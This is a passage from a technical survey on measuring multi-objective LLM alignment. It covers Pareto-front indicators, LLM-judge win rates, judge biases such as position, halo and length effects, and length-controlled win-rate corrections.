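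In an experiment with three objectives, Chen and colleagues also calculate both measures separately for different groups of preference vectors. CAGE does better than GenARM on both measures when users weight helpfulness and one other objective, but in one of the remaining groups its hypervolume is 0.28 lower. The hypervolumes over all 31 vectors, 7.26 for CAGE and 7.17 for GenARM, don't show this loss.

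### Distance from a reference front

Inverted generational distance (IGD) measures how closely a method's points approach a reference front P*. It is the average distance from each reference point v to the method's nearest point:

$$\text{IGD}(Y, P^*) = \frac{1}{|P^*|}\sum_{v \in P^*} \min_{y \in Y} \|v - y\|$$

A lower IGD is better. IGD needs a reference front but does not use the requested preference vectors. Tan and colleagues build this front by pooling the points from all the methods they compare and keeping the undominated ones.

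For A and B, the pooled front contains every point except (4, 4). A's IGD is 0.89 and B's is 1.18, so A ranks higher. If a third method adds (0, 9) and (9, 0) to the front, A's IGD rises to 1.67 and B's only to 1.25, which reverses the ranking although neither method has changed. Li and Yao warn that different reference sets can easily give inconsistent results.

IGD can score a dominated policy better than the policy that dominates it. If the reference front consists of (0, 10) and (10, 0), a policy at (5, 5) has an IGD of 7.07, while a policy at (6, 6), which dominates it, has a worse IGD of 7.21.

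Li and Yao describe two measures that need no reference front or reference point, because they compare two sets directly. The additive epsilon indicator is the smallest amount that, added to every score in one set, would make that set cover the other. A would need 2 points to cover B, but B would need only 1 to cover A, so B does better. Its weakness is that it depends only on the worst mismatch. If one policy is a point better on nine objectives and another is a point better on the tenth, the indicator rates them as equal.

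Li and Yao's own measure, dominance move, is the smallest total improvement that would let one set cover the other. A would cover B if (2, 6) rose to (2, 8) and (6, 2) to (8, 2), a total improvement of 4. B would cover A if (1, 8) rose to (2, 8), (4, 4) to (5, 5) and (8, 1) to (8, 2), also a total of 4, so the methods tie. Both measures compare or add differences across objectives, so they need rewards on a common scale.

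### Spread and sparsity

Spread measures how wide a range of trade-offs a method offers. Tan and colleagues calculate maximum spread from the highest and lowest scores on each of K objectives:

$$\text{spread} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\max_{y \in Y} y_k - \min_{y \in Y} y_k\right)^2}$$

A's spread is 4 and B's is 7. Bad policies can raise the spread, even though a higher spread is supposed to be better. If A's first policy got much worse, moving from (2, 6) to (−10, 6), A's spread would rise to 11.7. On BeaverTails, Tan and colleagues report a spread of 1.4 for PLC and 0.6 for RiC. PLC's hypervolume is also about 32 per cent higher, so its wider range probably includes some useful policies, but the spread alone could not show that.

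Sparsity measures the gaps between neighbouring points. For two objectives, *Hypervolume Maximization* (2023) sorts the points along the front and takes the largest squared distance between neighbours:

$$\text{sparsity} = \max_i \sum_{j=1}^{2}\left(y_j^{(i)} - y_j^{(i+1)}\right)^2$$

A's sparsity is 10 and B's is 25, and a lower value means a denser front. With more than two objectives, the paper averages the squared distances instead of taking the largest, so its sparsity figures for two objectives are not comparable with those for three.

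A method whose policies all land on the same point has a perfect sparsity of zero. MAESTRO came close to this when its front collapsed on the summarisation task with the replacement scorer. Testing more preference vectors also usually lowers sparsity, even if the method is no better. Neither spread nor sparsity shows whether the policies are good, and Li and Yao note that measures of diversity alone often conflict with dominance. Spread and sparsity are useful mainly for describing a front that readers can also see in a plot.

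### Choosing a measure

Researchers should choose the measure before they see the results, according to the decision that the comparison will inform:

| Decision | What to compare | Better method in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Serve one known preference | Weighted score for that preference vector | A for (0.5, 0.5), B for (1, 0) |
| Serve many users with different preferences | Mean inner product, weighted by how many users want each balance | B, unless more than two thirds want an even balance |
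| Protect the worst-served users | Minimum scalarised return, measured from a meaningful zero | A |

If there is only one user, whose preference is known, researchers don't need to summarize the whole front, because the policies for other preferences don't affect that user. With many users, an evenly spaced grid of preferences is a guess about how common each preference is, so researchers should say what mixture of users they assume. They should also put the rewards on a common scale. If some users must not fall below a certain level, the lowest result among those users should decide the comparison, even when another method has a better average.

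Hypervolume is most useful when nobody yet knows which preferences users will have. Papers should report it with the mean inner product and the minimum scalarised return, because it does not measure whether users get the balance they request.

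## Computing a win rate and what it leaves out

Every summary so far starts from a numerical score for each response, so it depends on how the reward model is scaled. A win rate avoids this because it counts only which of two responses a judge prefers. The percentage is easy to understand, but it depends on the opponent and on how the judge weighs the objectives.

### From verdicts to a percentage

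The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose the prompts, the opponent and one operating point for each method before seeing any verdicts.
2. Generate a response to each prompt from the method and from its opponent.
3. Show each pair to the judge twice, reversing the order the second time.
4. Give the method 1 for a prompt if it wins in both orders, 0 if it loses in both, and 0.5 otherwise.
5. Average these results over the prompts and attach an interval.

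If W is the share of prompts that the method wins and T is the share of ties, the win rate and its standard error over n prompts are

$$\text{WR} = W + \frac{T}{2}, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{W + T/4 - \text{WR}^2}{n}}$$

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) includes AlpacaEval, a common test set. With its 805 prompts, no ties and a win rate near 50 per cent, the 95 per cent interval extends about 3.5 percentage points either way. A win rate of 52 per cent is therefore compatible with no difference between the methods. If half the prompts end in ties, the interval shrinks to about 2.4 points either way.

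Showing each pair twice produces 1,610 verdicts, but the two verdicts on a pair are not independent. Treating them as independent would give an interval of 2.4 points, which is too narrow if there are few ties. Bootstrapping over prompts avoids this mistake if both verdicts on a pair stay in the same row. When two methods are compared against the same opponent, the quantity to bootstrap is the difference between their win rates.

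The order matters because LLM judges have position bias, a tendency to favour the response in a particular position. If a judge always picked the first response, a method that always came first would win every comparison. Judging each pair again in reverse order would turn all of those wins into ties. Randomising the order also removes the advantage on average, but leaves more noise in individual verdicts.

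Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured this bias on AlpacaEval in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They compared three models at a time and checked whether reversing the order of the responses changed which one the judge preferred. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, at least one of the three preferences changed on more than 96 per cent of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo was much more consistent. The researchers averaged the judge's probabilities over both orders, which keeps more information than a rule based on verdicts. If a judge favours a response with probability 0.9 in one order and 0.4 in the other, the average is 0.65, whereas the rule in step 4 records a tie.

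Papers also treat ties differently. Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026), in *MGDA-Decoupled*, trained small models with a separate DPO loss for each of four objectives. GPT-4o compared the models' responses with the highest-rated response to each prompt in the UltraFeedback dataset. On honesty, their main method won 29.2 per cent of comparisons with one of the models, tied 47.2 per cent and lost 23.6 per cent. The same verdicts can produce five different figures:

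| Treatment of ties | Result |
|---|---|
| Count only wins | 29.2% |
| Count ties as wins | 76.4% |
| Count ties as half | 52.8% |
| Leave ties out | 55.3% |
| Subtract losses from wins | +5.6 points |

Janiak and colleagues count ties as wins, while Vári-Kakas and colleagues subtract losses from wins and call the result the net win rate. A gap between two methods is twice as large in net win rate as in a win rate that counts each tie as half a win. Papers should report wins, ties and losses so that readers can convert between these measures.

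Evaluators also have to choose whether to let the judge declare a tie. Xu and colleagues found that allowing ties increased position bias and made the judge's preferences less consistent. But forcing a choice makes little sense when two responses don't differ on the quality being judged. Vári-Kakas and colleagues attribute the many ties on honesty partly to creative prompts, where the responses often contain no factual claims to check.

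### The judge's implicit weights

Suppose a frank policy is one unit more helpful than a guarded policy on every prompt, and one unit less harmless. A judge gives helpfulness a weight of w and harmlessness a weight of 1 − w. The frank policy's weighted lead is w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1. If the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model, it picks the frank policy with probability

$$P(\text{frank wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2w - 1)}}$$

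The frank policy wins 59.9 per cent of comparisons at w = 0.7 and 40.1 per cent at w = 0.3, even though the responses are the same. On 805 prompts, either result would be clearly different from 50 per cent, so a paper could report a significant win or a significant loss for the frank policy depending on which judge it used.

A reader cannot recover the trade-off from the win rate, because different trade-offs can produce the same rate. A judge with even weights would also pick the frank policy 59.9 per cent of the time if it were 1.8 units more helpful and one unit less harmless. The win rate also depends on the judge's weights. In the running example, raising the weight on the first objective from 0.5 to 0.65 cuts the win rate of A, which scores (5, 5), against B, which scores (8, 1), from 62 to 37 per cent.

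Real judges differ in this way. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, asked 21 LLM judges to compare 50,013 pairs of responses, overall and on 87 attributes, such as clarity and correctness. They then fitted a formula like the one above, with a weight for each attribute, to predict each judge's overall choices.

Pairs of judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9 per cent of attribute comparisons, after Cao and colleagues excluded two judges with severe position bias. In one case, the 19 remaining judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans. All 19 found one plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer on insight found the other more insightful.

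The fitted weights help explain such splits. Their correlation between judges averaged only 0.61, although each judge's weights were very similar when Cao and colleagues fitted them to separate halves of the data. One judge, Gemma-3-27B, gave empathy more weight than correctness. Weights are not the whole explanation, because the judges also disagreed about factual accuracy. When they chose different winners, they agreed on accuracy in only 64.2 per cent of comparisons.

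Listing the criteria in the instructions does not make a judge weigh them equally. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, asked judges for an overall preference and for preferences on five criteria. Across the models they tested, the overall score had an average correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness, 0.73 with safety and 0.11 with conciseness.

These correlations do not measure how much weight the judges gave each criterion. Most of the models had nearly the same safety score, which leaves too little variation to measure a correlation well. The near-perfect correlation for style could also mean that the judges decided which response they preferred and then rated its style to match.

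A second experiment by Feuer and colleagues is more direct because it changed one feature of a model's responses at a time. Making the tone sarcastic cut the model's score by 96 per cent, while making an important fact in each response wrong cut it by only 13 per cent. Few developers would choose to give tone so much more weight than accuracy. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model by current standards, so the exact percentages may not apply to newer judges.

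### The choice of opponent

Comparing every method with one shared baseline takes less work than comparing the methods with each other. But one method can have a higher win rate against the baseline than another and still lose when the two are compared directly.

This can happen even if the judge is perfectly consistent on each prompt. In this invented example, three kinds of prompt are equally common, and the judge ranks three policies differently on each:

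| Kind of prompt | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | X | Y | Z |
| Personal advice | Y | Z | X |
| Risky requests | Z | X | Y |

In a direct comparison, X beats Y on coding and risky requests and wins 67 per cent of the time. With Z as the baseline, however, Y looks much better than X, because Y wins 67 per cent of comparisons and X wins 33 per cent. These preferences are non-transitive because they form a cycle in which X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X.

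LLM judges can also produce cycles on a single prompt. Xu and colleagues tested four groups of three models and found cycles on 4.0 to 8.5 per cent of instructions with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and on 21 to 23 per cent with GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo produced the most cycles when the three models were similar in quality. This is a concern for alignment papers, which often compare variants of the same model. Position bias caused some of the cycles, but others remained on instructions where reversing the order of the two responses never changed GPT-4-Turbo's preference.

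Xu and colleagues then compared 20 models with each other, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. They found no cycles in the models' average win rates, but the sizes of the wins were inconsistent. GPT-4-Turbo, which was also one of the competitors, had a 50 per cent win rate against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o had 68 per cent against Claude 3 Opus. The Bradley–Terry model would predict that GPT-4-Turbo beats Claude 3 Opus 68 per cent of the time, but the actual win rate was 72 per cent.

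Small inconsistencies like this can reorder models that are close together. When each of the 20 models was used as the baseline in turn, only 20 per cent kept the same rank throughout. This figure exaggerates the reordering, because two neighbours that swap places both count as having changed rank. The experiment also used only two judges, both now old, so it does not show how often current judges produce cycles.

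A head-to-head comparison can also show that a higher win rate against the baseline means little. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, compared DPO with LN-DPO, a version that adjusts for response length. They used a reward model to decide each win. Against the fine-tuned starting model, DPO won 60.7 per cent of comparisons, and LN-DPO's win rate was 2.1 per cent higher. Against each other, LN-DPO won 49.5 per cent and DPO won 49.0 per cent, with the rest tied.

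The baseline's strength also affects how small an improvement a test can detect. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a small improvement in quality raises the win rate most when the method and the baseline are evenly matched. If the method already wins 95 per cent of the time, detecting the same improvement takes about five times as many prompts as it would at 50 per cent. A weak starting model is therefore a poor baseline for telling two strong methods apart.

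Xu and colleagues recommend a round-robin tournament, in which every model faces every other, followed by a Bradley–Terry fit to give each model one score. With an adjustment for response length, this raised the rank correlation with a leaderboard based on human votes from 0.950 to 0.964. A round robin of five methods has ten pairings, which requires 16,100 verdicts on AlpacaEval if each pair of responses is judged in both orders.

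The fitted scores should not replace the table of head-to-head results. In the invented example, the Bradley–Terry fit would give X, Y and Z the same score, although each beats one rival and loses to the other. If a paper's claim is that a new method beats a particular rival, it should report the direct comparison between the two.

### A separate win rate for each objective

Researchers can avoid relying on the judge's implicit weights by asking it about each objective separately. In the example of the frank and guarded policies, the frank one would win 73.1 per cent of comparisons on helpfulness and 26.9 per cent on harmlessness. Readers can then see the trade-off and apply their own weights.

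Vári-Kakas and colleagues report results this way. Their method, MGDA-Decoupled, looks for an update that improves all four objectives and gives extra weight to objectives that seem far from their best values. MGDA-Normalised is a variant that discards that information. These are the net win rates for two training methods on Qwen2.5-0.5B, along with those for the untrained starting model:

| Model | Instruction following | Honesty | Helpfulness | Truthfulness | Overall |
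|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGDA-Decoupled | −52.0 | −43.7 | −57.1 | −51.4 | −59.4 |
| MGDA-Normalised | −52.7 | −42.6 | −56.8 | −51.0 | −60.0 |
| Starting model | −57.4 | −45.2 | −61.4 | −54.9 | −64.1 |

All the figures are negative because the small model usually lost to the highest-rated response in the dataset. MGDA-Normalised is ahead on three of the four objectives, but MGDA-Decoupled is ahead overall. GPT-4o may have weighted instruction following more than the other objectives, or responded to a quality outside the four. The overall lead is only 0.6 points, so it could also be noise. The overall win rate alone would show only that MGDA-Decoupled came first.

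The separate figures need intervals too. Vári-Kakas and colleagues write that, for both models they trained, MGDA-Decoupled strictly dominates a method with fixed, equal weights on all four objectives. The eight gaps in net win rate range from 0.3 to 1.4 points. They tested for significant improvements over the starting models, but not over the equal-weights method. A paired bootstrap of these gaps would show how many are likely to be real.

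Asking a judge about several qualities can also reveal side effects. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) adjusted a model's internal activations to make its answers about climate change emphasise one value, such as social justice. A judge compared each answer with one from the unadjusted model and picked the one that emphasised the target value more. It also compared the two answers on three other values. The researchers subtracted the average win rate on the other values from the win rate on the target.

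The correction to the method raised the difference between the win rate on the target value and the average on the other values from 5.9 to 14.0 points. The win rate on the target rose only from 55.2 to 56.8 per cent, while the average on the other values fell from 49.4 to 42.9 per cent. Most of the improvement would not have shown up if the judge had been asked only about the target.

A judge may be more reliable on some objectives than on others. Janiak and colleagues compared an LLM judge with human annotators on 1,920 question–response pairs. The two agreed on 98.4 per cent of pairs for safety, 77.6 per cent for factuality and 63.2 per cent for conciseness. The safety figure may overstate the judge's reliability, because agreement can be high when most pairs deserve the same label. Even so, a conciseness win rate from this judge needs more caution than a safety win rate.

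### When one quality affects the verdict on another

Asking about each quality separately does not guarantee that the ratings will be independent. People who rate several qualities often let a general impression influence all of them, which psychologists call the halo effect. An LLM judge may similarly favor a well-written response even when the question is only about harmlessness.

Suppose the judge comparing the frank and guarded policies is asked only about harmlessness but still gives helpfulness a fifth of the weight. The frank policy's weighted lead becomes 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so it wins 35.4 per cent of comparisons instead of 26.9 per cent, which makes the trade-off look milder than it is. If the two policies were equally harmless, the more helpful one would win 55.0 per cent of comparisons on harmlessness, falsely suggesting an improvement.

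*LLM Judges as Raters*, a 2026 audit of automatic essay scoring, found signs of this effect when it compared LLM judges with two human raters on each of two sets of essays. The judges' median halo score was 0.19 on one set and 0.37 on the other, and no judge had a higher score than the more affected human rater. The scores depended heavily on the statistical calibration, and marking essays differs from comparing two responses, so the audit gives no correction that researchers could apply to a win rate.

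One precaution is to ask about each quality in a separate request, as Cao and colleagues did. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does the same for its main results, citing earlier work on halo effects in people and related effects in LLM judges. This stops the judge's answer to one question from influencing the next, but the judge still sees the whole response each time.

Researchers can test a judge directly with pairs of responses that differ in only one quality. For example, they could take harmless responses, rewrite them to be more helpful without adding any risk, and ask the judge which version is less harmful. If the more helpful versions win much more than half the time, the judge's harmlessness verdicts partly measure helpfulness.

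### The case for one overall verdict

An overall win rate can capture qualities that nobody thought to measure as separate objectives. A response may be helpful and harmless by a paper's definitions but also repetitive, confusing or wrong about something important. A person choosing between two assistants would notice these faults, and a judge who is free to consider everything might notice them too.

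Cao and colleagues provide some indirect evidence for this. Even with 87 attributes, their formula predicted judges' overall choices with only about 82 per cent accuracy. The remaining 18 per cent may include random errors, preferences that depend on the question, and qualities missing from the list. A paper with two or four objectives will probably miss more qualities.

The overall verdict is most useful when the judge's priorities resemble those of the intended users. Researchers can test this by collecting overall preferences from a sample of those users. If the priorities differ, researchers can keep the judge's separate verdicts and combine them differently. Cao and colleagues did this by fitting new weights to reference labels, which came from people, AI systems or benchmarks. Average agreement with held-out labels rose from 66.5 to 72.0 per cent, and all 21 judges improved.

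Listing the criteria in the judge's instructions gives researchers less control over the weights than combining separate verdicts does. When Cao and colleagues gave the small judge Qwen3.5-4B six criteria, its agreement with the reference labels rose from 63.8 to 66.8 per cent, but its fitted weights moved further from the target weights. Researchers who want a particular balance should therefore combine the separate verdicts themselves, publish the weights, and report the judge's own overall win rate beside the result.

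## Separating length from quality in win rates and reward scores

Response length can sway a judge even when the judge's instructions don't mention length. Training on preferences also tends to make a model's answers longer. Part of a method's higher win rate or reward may therefore come from length alone, and researchers need to estimate how much.

### Why longer answers win

A longer answer has room for more information, which people often want. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, prompted GPT-4 Turbo to write several kinds of answer. The same model judged each one against its ordinary answer to the same question. Detailed answers won more than half of the comparisons and concise answers won far fewer. The judge was responding to added content, not just to length, since an ordinary answer pasted three times in a row lost more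 often than it won, and so did long answers full of unrelated details.

A judge can still value extra content more than readers do. In one example from Hu and colleagues, the question was whether a tweet calling someone an idiot was offensive. The judge chose a redundant answer of more than 500 words, while people chose a much shorter one.

Reward models also give detailed answers higher scores. Hu and colleagues used ten reward models to score concise, ordinary and detailed answers, and all ten scored the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest. This is weak evidence of bias, because the detailed answers may have been better.

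*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives stronger evidence. A slight preference for length in its training data became a strong one in the reward model. In its WebGPT dataset of questions and answers, people preferred the longer response in only 55.7 per cent of pairs. When a reward model trained on those pairs scored eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.72. Most of the model's confident, correct rankings were of pairs where people had preferred the longer response, while most of its confident mistakes were on pairs where they had preferred the shorter one.

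### How much of a reward gain comes from length

Singhal and colleagues estimated the effect of length by sorting responses into buckets 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of a word). They calculated how much the average reward in each bucket rose after training, then averaged these gains, weighting each bucket by its number of responses. The result is the gain in reward between responses of similar length.

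Here is an invented example with two buckets:

| | Short responses | Long responses | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% of responses, reward 1.0 | 20% of responses, reward 2.0 | 1.2 |
| After training | 20% of responses, reward 1.1 | 80% of responses, reward 2.1 | 1.9 |

The average reward rises by 0.7 overall but by only 0.1 within each length bucket. The other 0.6, or 86 per cent of the gain, comes from writing long responses more often.

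Singhal and colleagues applied this method to 7-billion-parameter models trained with PPO on three datasets. Besides WebGPT, they used RLCD, which contains dialogues, and Stack, which contains technical questions:

| Dataset | Average tokens before training | Average tokens after training | Reward gain | Gain at similar length | Share due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 98% |
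| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 73% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 47% |

Singhal and colleagues summarise the share due to length as 70 to 90 per cent for WebGPT and RLCD. The figures for WebGPT and Stack are less reliable than the one for RLCD, because on those two datasets few responses from before and after training had similar lengths. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a stronger KL penalty, under which the average WebGPT response after training was 120 tokens long. The share due to length was then 85 per cent for WebGPT, 81 per cent for RLCD and 44 per cent for Stack.

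They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded responses only for being close to a target length. A panel of LLM judges compared the resulting policies with the starting models. The length-only policies won 56 per cent of comparisons on WebGPT, 64 per cent on RLCD and 59 per cent on Stack. Policies trained with the real reward models won 58, 63 and 58 per cent.

On WebGPT, choosing the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of 48 per cent. The length-only policy averaged 118 tokens but had a higher win rate, so the judges were probably not rewarding length alone. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy lengthened its responses by adding description. Still, the experiment shows that a win rate of 58 per cent is poor evidence that a reward model taught a policy anything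 beyond writing longer responses.

Better answers don't have to be longer. On Stack, the researchers trained another reward model on data in which longer and shorter responses won equally often. The resulting policy's responses averaged 148 tokens, fewer than the starting model's, and won 57 per cent of comparisons with those of the policy from ordinary training. The same method failed on RLCD, where the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

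These models are old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. The bucket method works with any policy and reward model and needs no further training.

### The length-controlled win rate

The best-known correction for win rates comes from Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. They estimate what a model's win rate would be if its responses were as long as the baseline's. On each of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, GPT-4 Turbo gives a probability that the model's response is better than the baseline's. The correction has four steps:

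1. Record the judge's probability and the difference in length for every prompt.
2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the probability from the model, the length difference and the prompt.
3. Set the length difference to zero and leave everything else unchanged.
4. Average the predicted probabilities over the prompts.

The regression has the form

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi\,\tanh(\Delta L / s)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\Big)$$

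where σ is the logistic function, which converts log-odds into a probability.

- The model term is the general advantage of model m over baseline b.
- In the length term, ΔL is the response's length minus the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference across prompts. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so extra length matters less and less. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model.
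- In the prompt term, γ measures how difficult prompt x is for the baseline. The ψ coefficients allow a model to do relatively better or worse on such prompts.

Dubois and colleagues estimate γ once from all the models on the leaderboard, then fit the other coefficients separately for each model. Adding a new model therefore leaves the old scores unchanged. Like an ordinary win rate, the corrected figure is 50 per cent when the baseline is compared with itself, and a score of 60 per cent becomes 40 when the two models are swapped.

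Suppose a method is worse than the baseline by 0.2 in log-odds, φ is 0.66, and the method's response to a typical prompt is one standard deviation longer. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, length adds 0.5. Ignoring the prompt term, the two win rates are

$$\sigma(-0.2 + 0.5) = 57.4\%, \qquad \sigma(-0.2) = 45.0\%$$

The correction turns the method's win into a loss. Doubling the length difference would raise the raw win rate only to 60.7 per cent, because tanh has almost levelled off.

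### What the correction changes

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. These are the win rates, in per cent, for three of the models:

| Model | Kind of answer | Raw | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Concise | 22.9 | 41.9 |
| | Standard | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| | Detailed | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Concise | 9.4 | 21.6 |
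| | Standard | 15.8 | 30.2 |
| | Detailed | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | Concise | 9.2 | 18.2 |
| | Standard | 15.7 | 25.3 |
| | Detailed | 24.4 | 30.3 |

Across all the models tested, the variation between the three prompts fell from about 25 per cent of the average win rate to 10 per cent. Asking Claude 2.1 for detail still raises its controlled win rate by five points, enough to match that of GPT-4's standard answers. The regression cannot show whether this gain comes from useful detail or from too small a correction for length.

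On the public leaderboard, models with short answers gained most. GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. Several open models with long answers fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues say this is consistent with developers having exploited the judge's preference for length.

Length control can also change the order of methods in recent papers. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP2DPO*, use language models to decide how strongly each preference pair should influence DPO training. They report both kinds of win rate on AlpacaEval, here for two starting models:

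| Starting model | Training | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | DPO | 18.89% | 7.45% |
| Qwen3-4B | SP2DPO | 18.01% | 7.55% |
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 26.77% | 32.57% |
| Mistral-7B | SP2DPO | 27.76% | 31.23% |

For both starting models, the method with the higher raw win rate has the lower length-controlled win rate. The gaps are at most 1.3 points, so chance could explain the reversals. The difference between the starting models is much larger. Length control cuts Qwen's win rates by more than half but raises Mistral's, which suggests that Qwen's answers were longer than the baseline's and Mistral's were shorter.

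### Agreement with human rankings

Dubois and colleagues compared AlpacaEval's rankings with those of Chatbot Arena, which are based on people's votes. Controlling for length raised the rank correlation between them from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The improvement had a p-value of 0.07, so the evidence for it was only suggestive.

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, repeated the comparison with 23 models and found lower correlations, 0.761 for the raw win rate and 0.746 for the length-controlled one. For example, Gemma 2 9B has a higher controlled win rate than Llama 3.1 405B (44.9 per cent against 39.2 per cent), but the Llama model is 52 places higher in the Arena ranking. The raw win rates put these two models in the same order as the Arena.

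Liu and colleagues think the correlations fell because they tested stronger models, which are harder to rank. They also used Arena's style-controlled ranking. Style control applies a similar regression to human votes, adding terms for length and for formatting such as headings, lists and bold text. The ranking then uses only the models' own terms, which removes the effects of style. Unexpectedly, the length-controlled win rate matched this ranking no better than the raw win rate did. When Liu and colleagues averaged each AlpacaEval ranking with the ranking from an instruction-following test, the length-controlled version had the higher correlation, at 0.925 against 0.891.

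A correlation of 0.98 from 2024 is weak support for a comparison between two alignment methods today. The two methods usually start from the same model, so they are likely to be much closer together than the models on a public leaderboard. AlpacaEval's default judge is also a version of GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023, so its results cannot show how strongly newer judges favour length.

### What the correction assumes

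The fit estimates φ from how a method's results vary between prompts. If the method's answers are so consistently longer than the baseline's that tanh is close to 1 on every prompt, the length term is almost constant and the fit cannot separate it from the model term. Dubois and colleagues add a penalty that keeps φ small unless the data clearly support a larger value, so the correction removes little and the method may keep most of its advantage.

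Length may also correlate with quality. If a method produces longer responses on the prompts it handles best, φ will include some of the benefit of handling them well. Setting the length difference to zero then removes part of the score that came from quality.

The penalty on φ is meant to prevent a form of cheating. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The resulting set of answers had a raw win rate of 3.7 per cent. Without the penalty, its length-controlled win rate was 25.9 per cent, because the regression attributed most of the losses to shortness. With the penalty, it was 12.2 per cent, still more than three times the raw rate.

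A policy that refuses too many questions could produce a similar pattern by accident. Its refusals would be short and usually lose, while its full answers would be longer and win more often. Length control might then raise its win rate as if it had written full answers in place of the refusals. In comparisons involving harmlessness, researchers should count refusals separately and check whether removing them changes the controlled win rate.

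Dubois and colleagues also tested two simpler corrections. The length-balanced win rate averages the win rates on two sets of prompts, those where the model's response is longer and those where it is shorter. The length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average length difference.

| Measure | Correlation with Arena | Variation between length prompts | Points gained by cutting answers |
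|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The length-balanced rate is easy to explain, but it becomes noisy when one method's responses are nearly always longer. Suppose a method gives the longer response on 90 per cent of 805 prompts, and wins 60 per cent of those and 40 per cent of the rest. Its raw win rate is 58 per cent and its balanced win rate is 50 per cent. The margin of error grows from 3.4 to 5.6 points, because half of the balanced figure depends on about 80 prompts.

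### Comparing answers of similar length

Hu and colleagues avoid the regression by comparing each response with a reference answer of similar length. For their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, GPT-4 Turbo wrote five reference answers to every AlpacaEval prompt, one in each 200-word band from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words. The judge compares a 250-word response, for example, with the reference in the 200–400-word band.

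They used AdapAlpaca to check how much of DPO's benefit comes from length. In TÜLU 2, a family of open models, DPO increased the average response from about 200 words to about 280. These are the win rates before and after DPO:

| Model size | AlpacaEval | Gain | AdapAlpaca | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 3.60% to 8.33% | 4.73 | 5.84% to 9.04% | 3.20 |
| 13 billion | 4.35% to 10.82% | 6.47 | 8.07% to 13.17% | 5.10 |
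| 70 billion | 7.34% to 15.67% | 8.33 | 10.94% to 17.90% | 6.96 |

DPO raises win rates at every model size, even when response lengths are similar. Matching the lengths removes between 16 and 32 per cent of the gain measured in percentage points, and between a third and nearly half of the gain measured in log-odds. The two measures differ because the models start from higher win rates on AdapAlpaca, and at these low levels the same improvement in log-odds adds more percentage points when the starting rate is higher.

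Matching also has problems. The bands are wide, so a 210-word response may be compared with a 390-word reference. Making GPT-4 Turbo stretch a reference to 900 words may also lower the reference's quality, which would make long-winded methods look better. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that forcing an answer to a particular length can change its quality. Because methods whose responses differ in length are compared with different references, their win rates no longer share a baseline.

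### When length is part of the quality

Removing the effect of length makes sense only if length is not part of what users want. Hu and colleagues collected human judgments comparing three kinds of GPT-4 Turbo answers with the model's ordinary answers. One kind came from a prompt that asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers.

| Kind of answer | Human win rate | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled |
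|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The raw win rates are much closer to the human ones than the length-controlled win rates are. Human raters preferred detailed answers to concise ones by a margin of 51 points and the judge did so by 50, so in this test the judge's preference for detail was no stronger than people's. Length control reduced the judge's margin to 19 points.

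Hu and colleagues go too far in taking this as evidence that the length-controlled win rate is flawed, because the human raters compared answers of different lengths, while the controlled rate is an estimate for answers of equal length. The raw rate is the better guide to which answers people would choose, while the controlled rate is more useful for finding out whether training improved anything besides length. But if people choose longer answers because they contain useful facts, the controlled rate leaves out part of the improvement.

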